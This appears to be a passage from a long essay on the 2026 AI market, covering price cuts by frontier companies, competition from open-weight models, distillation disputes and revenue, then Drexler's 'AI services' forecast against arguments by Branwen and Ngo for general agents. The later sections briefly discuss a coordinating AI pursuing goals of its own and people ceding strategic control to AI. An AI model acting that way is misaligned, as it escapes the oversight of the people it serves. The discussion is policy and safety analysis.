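Suppliers are more confident that cheap models are good enough. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), the head of DevRev, which sells customer-support software, reports that open-weight and frontier models had almost the same accuracy on office tasks, though DevRev designed the test. Jerry Tang, whose company Atlas Cloud sells access to many models, recommends open ones as better value, but even he told Tan that closed models remain best for heavy work such as coding and video generation.

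### Overshoot in AI and in the older cases

Experts found overshoot in only 17 of Christensen's 77 cases, fewer than for any other element of his theory. Frontier AI would probably also fail the survey's test, which requires that most customers be oversupplied, because customers on OpenRouter kept moving to better models in 2025 and buyers still paid more for the best ones in 2026. It might pass Christensen's looser test, which does not require a majority, in areas such as translation. AT&T would not count as an oversupplied customer, because some of its work needs a premium model.

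The closest match among the older cases is local computer networks, where customers kept finding uses for more capacity. But a company could not buy a fast network for some messages and a slow one for the rest, while AT&T can choose a different model for each request. Frontier companies can therefore lose revenue on easy tasks even if few of their customers have more capability than they need overall.

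## How frontier companies responded with cheaper models

In Christensen's pattern, incumbents give up the bottom of the market because the same effort earns more in the next tier up. OpenAI instead competed for low-priced work. Google already sold cheap models but charged more for its newest one, Anthropic stayed out of the cheapest tier, and Meta gave a large model away.

### OpenAI's price cuts

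OpenAI cut the output price of its reasoning model o3 by 80% in 2025, according to *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-OSS, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and GPT-5-Nano, a closed, low-priced model.

The cuts became steeper in 2026. OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into three tiers, with Sol and Terra for complex work and Luna for simple work. It then cut Luna's price by 80%, close to the prices of Chinese models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Value-for-Money AI Reshapes Competitive Landscape*. On September 22 it released GPT-6 Luna, a better and cheaper successor. Its prices are listed in Franzen (2026), *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. The last column of the table below gives the cost of a request with 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

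| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | $1.00 | $6.00 | 0.90 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna after the cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | 0.18 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.08 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 | 0.07 cents |

Agents usually read far more than they write. If 90% of the tokens are input, a million tokens cost 14 cents on GPT-6 Luna and 15.4 cents on V4 Flash, so OpenAI's model is slightly cheaper. These are list prices per token, not per task.

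OpenAI also cut prices in its higher tiers. GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, less than half the summer price of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on October 26 at $1 and $5, half its predecessor's price and a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI reported that Terra's cost per task fell by about two-thirds on a test of professional work, while its score rose 15 points.

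Some customers may have got lower quality along with the lower prices. The developer Wes Winder objected that GPT-6 Sol scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on one coding test, and OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that GPT-6 Sol was the better model overall (吕, 2026, *最高降50%，OpenAI、Anthropic同日降价推新模型*).

OpenAI credits the September cuts to running its models more efficiently and reusing text they have already processed. 吕 credits pressure from Chinese open-weight models. Both explanations could be right, since efficiency makes a price cut affordable and competition gives a company a reason to pass on the savings. But some of the competition came from other incumbents. Anthropic released a cheaper model about an hour and a half after OpenAI did, and *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) treats the two releases as part of a price war between the two companies.

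### GPT-5-Nano and the average price of a token

Christensen would expect OpenAI to hesitate over a model like GPT-5-Nano, because it could take sales from more profitable models. Data from Vercel's gateway give some idea of whether it did. Vercel found that in July 2026, GPT-5-Nano accounted for 85% of the volume OpenAI added there, and the average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level.

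The average price can fall without existing customers paying less. If a company sells 100 tokens at $1 each and then another 100 at 10 cents each, its average price drops to 55 cents, but its revenue rises from $100 to $110.

At 58% of the June price, OpenAI needed 72% more volume to keep its gateway revenue steady. Total volume grew 59% and OpenAI's share rose, so OpenAI's volume grew by more than 59%. Spending on its models therefore fell by 8% at most, and may well have risen.

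The 85% figure makes a rise in spending more likely. If all of OpenAI's tokens apart from the added GPT-5-Nano volume cost the same on average as in June, the overall average price could fall to 58% of its June level only if total volume almost doubled. Spending would then have grown by at least 15%. Volume could have grown less if customers also moved existing work from OpenAI's expensive models to its cheap ones, which is the loss that incumbents fear in Christensen's theory. Vercel's figures do not rule that out, but they limit any such loss to a small fraction of OpenAI's sales there.

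OpenAI had also released a low-end model, GPT-5-Nano, nine months before DeepSeek's V4 Flash reached the gateway. GPT-5-Nano grew even though its tokens cost, on average, more than twice as much as V4 Flash's. This may be partly because OpenAI's customers could cut their bills without changing suppliers.

Whether OpenAI made money on this volume is less clear. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of running the models, and that borrowed money covers the difference. If that is true of GPT-5-Nano, OpenAI responded quickly but at a loss. It could also be true of the entrants, and then their low prices would not be evidence of low costs.

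### Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google had made fast, cheap Flash models a priority, according to The Asia Business Daily. But in May 2026, the month DeepSeek's V4 Flash reached Vercel's gateway, Google priced Gemini 3.5 Flash above the previous version. It then lost much of its personal-assistant traffic to DeepSeek. Of these companies, Google came closest to abandoning the low end of the market, the mistake disruption theory describes, but it kept the older, cheaper model on sale.

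Google did better with cheap image models. In July, its models generated 45% of the images on the gateway, overtaking OpenAI's 42%. Nearly all of Google's gain came from one lightweight model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Image.

Anthropic sold nothing in the cheapest tier, so its customers had to go elsewhere for the lowest prices, while OpenAI and Google customers could switch to a cheaper model from the same company. Vercel notes that the price competition was in the part of the market with the least money. DeepSeek's share of spending was still tiny, so Anthropic gave up very little revenue by staying out. Large steelmakers also gave up little when they left rebar to minimills, which later moved into more profitable kinds of steel.

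Anthropic cut prices at the higher end of the market with Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22. It cost 20% less per token than Opus 5 and 60% less for text it had already processed. Anthropic put the total saving at 40% and said Opus 5.5 matched its more expensive Claude Fable 5.1 on most tasks. The cuts helped Anthropic keep customers who might otherwise have moved to GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, but offered little to someone choosing between GPT-5-Nano and V4 Flash.

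Meta's Muse Spark Open had a different purpose. Meta published its weights in October, three days after releasing Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model. Patience points out that Meta has no cloud business or enterprise sales force and earns nothing directly from either model. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it loses few sales by giving a model away, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to compete with a free product. This makes Meta closer to an entrant in this market than to an incumbent protecting its income.

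### How distillation makes a cheap model

Distillation saves money because the cheaper model, called the student, learns good answers from a stronger model, called the teacher, instead of finding them through expensive trial and error.

The teacher's owner can train the student on the teacher's probabilities as well as the text of its answers. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the teacher is completing "The capital of Australia is" and assigns 90% to Canberra and 10% to Sydney. A student trained on these probabilities learns that Sydney is the likely mistake, which it couldn't learn from seeing only that Canberra came next.

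Training does this by reducing −Σ *p* ln *q*, where *p* is the teacher's probability for each token and *q* is the student's. If the student starts at 60% for Canberra and 40% for Sydney, the sum is about 0.55. It falls to its minimum, about 0.33, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Repeating this over billions of tokens gives the student much of the teacher's ability, and the student is much cheaper to run.

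In 2024, months before R1 appeared, Google announced that it had distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol and Luna inherited some of Astra's abilities. That would be consistent with distillation, but OpenAI attributes the two models' low prices to other improvements.

Outsiders can distil too, but they have less information because they normally see only the model's text, and some companies hide its full reasoning. They also pay the retail price, though this isn't a major obstacle. At the $30 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $120,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Outsiders still need a good base model, because a weak student model can't learn everything a strong teacher model does.

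### Accusations that entrants copied frontier models

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek wrote in the Nature version of the R1 paper that it had not deliberately put such outputs into V3's main training data, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers OpenAI's models had generated. By that account, some copying was accidental, and any company that trains on recent web pages would find it hard to avoid.

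In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) lists this dispute among several that set Anthropic apart from the rest of the industry. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own account records, which outsiders cannot check. It concerns how much text the companies collected and is little help in judging how much their models improved as a result.

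In a July statement from Anthropic, Dario Amodei argues that distillation lets Chinese companies build better models than their limited supply of chips would normally allow, because it needs much less computing power than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. The measured lag of about four to six months is consistent with this, but good engineering or the chip smuggling that Amodei also alleges could explain it too.

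The statement was a reply to a letter about open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley by coming close to American frontier models, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies used the letter to urge Washington not to restrict open weights. In the letter, which Willison quotes, the companies defend distillation as "a widely used technique" and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but OpenAI did, despite its earlier complaint about DeepSeek.

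Incumbents can also respond to a cheap rival by seeking rules that hinder it. Days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that makers of closed models stood to benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. Amodei denies ever seeking a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He does want tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation for national security reasons, and these measures would also raise his Chinese competitors' costs.

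Companies cannot easily stop distillation themselves. TNW (2026) reports that Amodei concedes they can often identify the accounts responsible only after much of the copying is done. A frontier company that spends heavily on a new ability should therefore expect a cheaper version from someone else within months.

### What would happen if frontier spending stopped

If entrants depend on frontier models' outputs to train their models, they need the incumbents to stay in business. Steel minimills similarly depended on integrated mills, which had made much of the steel that minimills melted as scrap. But scrap remains useful for decades, whereas an old model's outputs are little help in training a better one.

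If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped paying for larger models, customers would keep what they already had, because open weights stay available. The entrants could learn from the last frontier models for a few months, but then they would have to pay for their own advances, and either their costs would rise or their progress would slow.

Any slowdown would depend on how much entrants now borrow from other models. They can evidently do original research. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason without example solutions from any model, and Tunguz mentions that Moonshot has designed a new version of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. Tunguz nevertheless suspects that closed models drive the field forward while open ones quickly copy them and push prices down. He wonders whether this slows innovation, but concludes that competition tends to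 speed it up.

That answer depends on the leaders earning enough from each advance before others copy it. They are still spending, and Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future purchases, mostly of computing power and infrastructure.

### Why a price advantage shrinks

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, which means it halves about every three months. If an incumbent cut its price at that rate, an entrant that charged a fifth as much and made no further cuts would lose its advantage in seven and a half months. A price advantage as large as R1's over o1, about 27-fold, would last 15 months.

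Some of the 13-fold decline probably comes from entrants' own price cuts. If all prices fall at the same rate, the entrant remains five times cheaper, but customers save fewer dollars by switching. A task that costs $1 from the incumbent and 20 cents from the entrant would cost about 7.7 and 1.5 cents a year later, so the saving would fall from 80 cents to about 6. The cost of testing a new model and adapting software to it does not fall that fast, so customers have less reason to switch unless they have far more tasks to run by then.

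This applies only to work that stays the same. Customers who keep moving to harder tasks may not see their bills fall, and a cheaper supplier remains attractive to them.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue

Reuters initially reported Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, citing an investor who had attended a meeting with the company (Vinn, 2026, *Anthropic’s Q3 revenue surges 45% to nearly $17 billion*). Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing later gave a slightly higher figure. The numbers below come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

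| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, but its quarterly growth slowed to 47%, after revenue had multiplied about two and a half times in the second quarter. Anthropic reports that lower prices on new models and discounts for large customers reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, and with the same amount of use, growth would have been about 52%. Price cuts therefore explain only a small part of the slowdown, and even less if they attracted extra use.

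Mowshowitz (2026) offers other reasons in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*: users disliked several versions of Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, Fable's data storage rules put some customers off, and demand may be seasonally weak in the third quarter. Most of these reasons reflect ordinary competition between frontier companies. Cheap models may also have taken work from Anthropic, but its revenue figures don't separate the two causes.

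The price cuts may have mattered more for profit. Adding back $600 million without changing costs would raise the adjusted margin from 15% to about 18%, close to the second quarter's 19%. This calculation probably overstates the effect of the cuts, because some of the new models were probably cheaper to run as well. Anthropic attributes the lower margin mainly to computing power bought on short contracts, which costs much more than its long-term supply. The operating loss includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, and Anthropic would have made a profit without them. Opus 5.5 came out eight days before the quarter ended, so most of the effect of its lower prices will show up later.

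Anthropic also depends on a few large customers. Two of them accounted for about a fifth of its revenue in the first half of the year, or some $3.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Patience cites. Customers that large would recover the cost of switching almost immediately.

OpenAI's revenue appeared to shrink in October because two reported figures used different accounting methods. News outlets had reported annualized revenue (one month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $70 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* confirms that the company's own figure for September was almost $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the difference comes from sales through partners. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company,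 Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales of this kind. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic does.

Counted that way, the two companies were about the same size, since Anthropic's third quarter comes to $68 billion a year. Patience writes that chip and cloud stocks fell when the lower OpenAI figure came out, but the figure didn't mean OpenAI had lost customers.

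### Do open-weight models cap prices?

If open-weight models cap prices without winning the market, as Patience argues, prices should fall most where an open-weight model is a close substitute and hold up where there is none. OpenAI's prices in 2026 fit this fairly well. The input price of Luna, which competes with V4 Flash, fell about 90% in two steps, and the price of Sol, in the middle of the range, fell by more than half. Prices rose at the top of the range, where GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol.

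This is better evidence for the cap than Vercel's July data, which showed customers choosing cheaper models while list prices barely moved. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a September conference likewise credited open models and cheaper releases from OpenAI and Anthropic with helping businesses control costs. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have undercut each other somewhat anyway, and nobody has measured how much of the decline each cause explains.

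The cap may hurt other suppliers more than the leaders. The Asia Business Daily describes a popular chart with a line around every model that is both weaker and more expensive than DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger of the two V4 models. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fell just outside this "DeepSeek kill line", while most others fell inside it. The chart compares prices per token, so it makes models that finish a task in fewer tokens look more expensive than they are. But a company inside the line still has to cut its prices or find customers with another reason to stay. PitchBook puts Elon Musk's xAI in roughly that position, calling it a "forced participant" in the price war that loses more than $6 billion a year and has few ways to sell to large companies.

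## Whether cheap models point to a future of AI services

Price competition affects which companies earn money from AI. Some writers expect cheap models to change the form of AI as well, with many specialized services doing the work that others expect a general agent to do. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case for a future of AI services. It predates DeepSeek's models, and its argument does not depend on price. Drexler wrote it at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when most studies of highly advanced AI pictured a single agent pursuing its own goals.

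### Drexler's case for services

Drexler's limits cover a service's task, resources and running time, but not its knowledge. A translation system, for example, works better if it knows history, chemistry and psychology. A superintelligent one might know more about these subjects than any person, but it would still receive a text, return a translation and stop.

Drexler expects broad ability to come from many services, for reasons that also apply to human organizations. Organic chemistry and customer relations have little knowledge in common, so people can learn them separately, and there would be little benefit in merging the daily work of a chemist and a salesperson. Coordinating the two is a separate job that requires only part of what each knows. Drexler also cites a 2017 translation model in which small networks specialized during training without anyone assigning them roles. It used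 the mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek later adopted for V3. Since V3 is a single general model, the design is weaker evidence for separate services than it seemed in 2019.

A system with thousands of services needs a way to find the right one for each task. Drexler suggests describing each task and each service by a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar ones point in similar directions. If every vector has length 1, multiplying the corresponding numbers in two vectors and adding the products measures how closely they match. Suppose a task has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a translation service (1, 0) and a contract-review service (0.6, 0.8). The task scores 0.8 with translation and 0.96 with contract review, so it goes to contract review. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers. If no service is close enough, the task goes to a service that develops new ones.

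Drexler uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to develop new services, which a pool of services can have even if no single one is general. He argues that anything people want from advanced AI, such as a proof or a spacecraft design, is a service, and that no single service needs every ability. He concludes that combining all abilities in one self-modifying agent would give customers nothing extra and make the system harder to check. Developers of separate services can test each one alone and use some to criticize the work of others.

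Drexler both forecasts AI services and recommends them. Market evidence is relevant only to the forecast, because services could be the safer design even if every company built agents.

Advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and Drexler expects someone to build them unless others actively prevent it. He sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he considers systems that pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, an especially difficult problem.

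Drexler also uses "service" so broadly that his forecast is hard to test. A complete set of services, he writes, would include one that coordinates the others and lets users reach them through a seamless interface, much as a well-behaved general agent would. A user might be unable to tell such a set of services from a general agent.

In 2023 Drexler reconsidered the forecast in light of large language models. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but one language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialization easier, since developers can adapt a general model to a narrow job with a prompt or some fine-tuning. He still thought most uses of AI were well described as services. But he had argued that combining broad abilities in one system would be too complex, and he conceded that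 language models had weakened this argument and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He now considered their development likely, even though AI services had made them less valuable.

### Two later arguments from cheap and small models

In *Agents of Change* (2025), a Carnegie Mellon University policy brief, Krejsa and von Davier argue that cheap, customizable models make room for many specialized agents working alongside larger models in the cloud. They start from DeepSeek's R1, which they report ran at about 10% of the cost of comparable OpenAI models. A phone or office computer would handle simple requests and pass harder ones to the larger models. They cite two technical standards as early signs, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for connecting models to data and tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol for handing tasks between different developers' agents.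 They also cite early research in which agents that checked each other's work made fewer errors.

Krejsa and von Davier treat cheap models and small models as almost the same thing. They write that DeepSeek's model could run on a personal computer with little loss of performance, but R1 was far too large for that. More importantly, they expect agents that plan, make decisions and act on their own, rather than services in Drexler's sense. They describe the cost of running models as a serious bottleneck for such agents, so by their reasoning cheap models should lead to more autonomous AI.

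Belova and colleagues start from energy use. A general model is trained once but uses electricity every time it answers, and reasoning models use far more per question. They propose instead a "society" of small expert models, many running on people's own devices. A front-end model with broader training in a field would split a question into parts, send each part to a narrower specialist and combine the answers. For example, a question about a drug for a patient with kidney disease might be split between a pharmacology model and a kidney medicine model.

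This is closer to Drexler's design, but Belova and colleagues are proposing what researchers should build and don't report what customers choose. Much would depend on the front-end model, because small models manage long tasks poorly. Even the 8-billion-parameter coordinator that Nvidia researchers trained did well partly by calling GPT-5.

### From cheap models to services in four steps

The inference from cheap models to a future of services combines four claims:

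1. Cheap models win work from expensive ones.
2. The winning models are specialized.
3. Developers assemble AI systems from bounded services.
4. Demand for general agents therefore stays small.

Customers do use cheap models for a lot of work, at least by volume. By August 2026, open-weight models processed more than half of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for a much smaller share of the spending.

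Most of the winners, however, are general rather than specialized models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano. Cursor's Composer 2.5 kept its partial lead in quality for only about three weeks. This is a bigger problem for Belova and colleagues than for Drexler, because developers could build systems entirely from bounded services without using specialized models. A translation service, for example, can run on a general model.

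But if the winning models are general, their success gives no reason to expect a future of AI services. A customer can change models and leave the rest of the system alone. Google Cloud, for example, advertises that its customers can choose from more than 200 models and swap one for another while keeping their software's logic, tool connections and access rules. The table shows four possible arrangements.

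| | Frontier company's model | Cheaper rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded service** | Claude summarizes a phone call | V4 Flash summarizes a phone call |
| **General agent** | Claude runs an office agent | Kimi K3 runs an office agent |

Low-end disruption moves customers to cheaper suppliers, while Drexler's forecast is about how AI systems are organized. When DeepSeek displaced xAI and MiniMax in coding-agent traffic in May 2026, the supplier changed, but the work still came from coding agents.

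### How many models developers use

Vercel has the best data on whether developers combine many models. In April 2026, teams that sent at least 10 million requests a month regularly used an average of 35 models. Teams with 1 million to 10 million requests used 18, and those with 1,000 to 10,000 used three. In Vercel's example of a large system, a cheap model identifies what the user wants, a frontier model does the reasoning, and other models search documents, write summaries and read screenshots. Each model has a limited job, much as Drexler expected.

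The average of 35 gives limited information about how teams use models. Vercel counts a model as in regular use if a team sends it at least 100 requests in a month. A team with 10 million requests could send 100 to each of 34 models and the remaining 99.97% to one other model, and still count as using 35. Vercel also counts models per team, not per application, so a company with ten separate products might use only a few in each. Some models may be backups, since the gateway redirected about 3.5% of requests after an error, a delay or a usage limit.

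The same data show rapid growth in agent-like work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of tokens in requests that ended with the model calling a tool rose from 31.6% to 58.9%. Those requests were only 22.2% of all requests in April, so they averaged about five times as many tokens as other requests.

Vercel calls this work agentic, but a program can call tools without being a general agent. A customer-service program that looks up one order, reports its status and stops would be a service, while an agent might call hundreds of tools while pursuing a goal for days. The 58.9% figure includes both, so it shows that models increasingly act through other software, but not how long they act or who decides when they are finished.

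### Why cheap models may increase demand for agents

Low prices could help agents more than services, because agents use more tokens. Suppose a service needs one model call and saves a customer 50 cents of work, while an agent needs 200 calls and saves $10. At 10 cents a call, the service is worth buying, but the agent costs $20 and is not. If the price falls to 1 cent, the service becomes a slightly better bargain, and the agent, at $2, becomes worth buying.

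The example assumes that the cheaper model completes the task just as reliably, and small models often do not. But Moonshot designed Kimi K3 for long agent tasks, and customers evidently used it for them. So one of the most successful cheap entrants was competing for work that, under the services forecast, would stay small.

### One agent that uses many models

Google announced an agent for business customers on October 8, 2026 (Li, 2026, *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as ‘universal agent for work’*). The agent is always on and will have its own Gmail account, according to *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026). *Google Launches AI Agent For Enterprise Workflows* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that it sends each task to a suitable model while controlling costs. For now, it chooses between Gemini and Claude.

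In an example from DoNews' *请来Claude老祖，谷歌能借Agent翻身吗？* (2026), a Chinese article about the launch, a user asks the agent to arrange a meeting with the people in charge of a recent event. The agent searches the emails, chats and calendars it has permission to use, works out who those people are, finds a time and writes to them. It keeps the same memory and skills across Google's applications. Users can also create a "coworker" agent by describing its role.

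Other companies have similar products. According to DoNews, Elon Musk had announced a day earlier that Grok Bot would choose the best model for each task from options including Claude. OpenAI's Dots has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user leaves.

Agents that combine several models fit both the forecast of AI services and the forecast of general agents. Each model may receive a limited task, return a result and stop, so Drexler could call the whole system a set of services with a coordinator. But the system also stores the user's goal and a record of earlier work, and decides what to do next, which is what other people mean by a general agent.

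Counting models cannot show which description is better. Suppose an employee at one company uses one model to translate a contract, another to review it and a third to draft a reply, and checks each result before continuing. An employee at another company tells an agent to get the contract signed by Friday, and the agent calls the same three models. Both companies could pay the same amount for those calls, but only the second has let an AI decide what to do between them.

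Patience thinks the most important part of Google's launch is that it separates the agent from the model. Google can compete to supply the agent even where customers prefer Claude as the model, and whoever chooses the model for customers controls the relationship with them. If that is right, cheap and specialized models could multiply while becoming interchangeable parts of a few general agents. But the launches show only what suppliers hope to sell, not how much customers will use it.

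### Do agents outcompete tools?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that competition favors AI that acts on its own over "tool AI", which gives people information and leaves every action to them. Users of a map program, for example, want good directions because they ultimately want to get somewhere.

People also slow the process down. Branwen applies Amdahl's law, which describes how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If people account for a share *h* of the time and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster. In a trading system where a person accounts for half the delay, making the software 10 times faster makes the whole system 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast software could only double the speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. Branwen writes that from around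 2007, victories in chess between human-computer teams increasingly came from mistakes by the opposing human.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because learning involves choices about which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. In principle, an agent can do anything a tool can, since it can choose to answer a question and do nothing else. Branwen adds that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

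Much of this does not apply to Drexler, whose services are not limited to giving advice. He counts steering a car as a service, and an automatic trading program also has one narrow job. A company can automate a routine decision without buying a general agent. Drexler also argues that separate services can choose training data or search for better model designs, so a system can benefit from such choices without improving itself. Even if an agent can do everything a tool can, customers also care about its price and the damage it might do.

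Amdahl's law limits the gains from faster services more when people still have to connect them. If ten services each take a minute but an employee spends five minutes checking and forwarding every result, the employee accounts for 50 of the 60 minutes. Faster services would save at most 10 minutes, while automating the employee's part could save 50. The company then has a strong reason to buy an automated coordinator, and the disagreement is then about whether that coordinator would be a general agent.

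### Can services divide up every task?

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo responds to Drexler's theory of comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He agrees that services may replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything. But he thinks more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

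One reason is that many tasks are hard to divide. While writing his response, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He does not see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay. An AI system might still have parts, but Ngo expects parts that develop freely during training to work better than parts with roles people can understand.

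Later experiments with coding agents support both sides. In Gu and Lin's tests, small models could do the routine work of searching code and running tests for a frontier model. But when Samway and colleagues had cheaper models write the code itself, the results were worse than with the frontier model alone.

Ngo also argues that people use mostly the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services also need similar abilities, building those abilities into one system would probably be more efficient than rebuilding them in each service. Language models have largely proved him right about efficiency. He expected such a system to be the kind of general AI that safety researchers worry about, but it need not be. A company can use the same general model for thousands of separate translations, each with a clear end and no memory of the others.

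Ngo's objection about coordination is harder to answer. A system that combines services for any new task needs a broad understanding of the world and may have to follow complicated plans for a long time. If it pursues goals of its own, it can use all the other services to achieve them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether such a coordinator could compete with a unified one.

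Finally, Ngo expects companies to remove people from decisions. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategy, the company has little reason to keep the executive, and it may give the AI an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that competition pushes people to hand over quick tactical decisions more than strategic ones, because strategy involves higher stakes and less hurry, and people can evaluate the advice before acting on it. That argument holds only while people can still judge the advice, and Ngo expects them to lose that ability. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this outcome would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

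### Observations that would separate the forecasts

Evidence that could decide between the forecasts has to concern what systems do between one human decision and the next.

| What to observe | If services prevail | If general agents prevail |
|---|---|---|
| End point | Most systems finish a defined task and stop | Many systems keep a goal for weeks or months |
| Division of work | Developers or users set the main steps | The system chooses its steps as it goes |
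| New kinds of task | Someone builds or sets up another service | The same system starts from an instruction |
| Memory and access | Each service gets what its task requires | One system keeps memory and permissions across many tasks |
| Long projects | Combined services do as well as an agent at the same cost | The agent does better, and its lead grows with the length of the project |

The Gemini agent's shared memory and email account, and the option to create a coworker from a job description, point toward general agents, but data on how companies use agents would be stronger evidence. Companies that run agents could publish how many different kinds of task each agent handles and what share of spending goes to tasks that continue for more than a day without a person's approval. If both numbers stayed low while total AI use grew, "AI services" would be a better description than "general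 agents".

An experiment could compare two systems on long projects, one in which developers fix the sequence of services beforehand and one in which an agent plans the work itself. Researchers would give both the same models, tools and budget, so neither a cheaper supplier nor a better model could explain a difference in results. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index would suit this test because they are real jobs of varying length. Developers would also have to record the time they spent designing each sequence, because a service that needs weeks of preparation for every new project could be more expensive even if it produced better work.

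Any such test needs to set a limit on what counts as a service before the results are in. One possible rule is that a service must stop or return to a person within a day and may not give itself a new goal. An agent that arranged one meeting would count as a service under that rule, but an AI coworker that decided which meetings to arrange each week would not.
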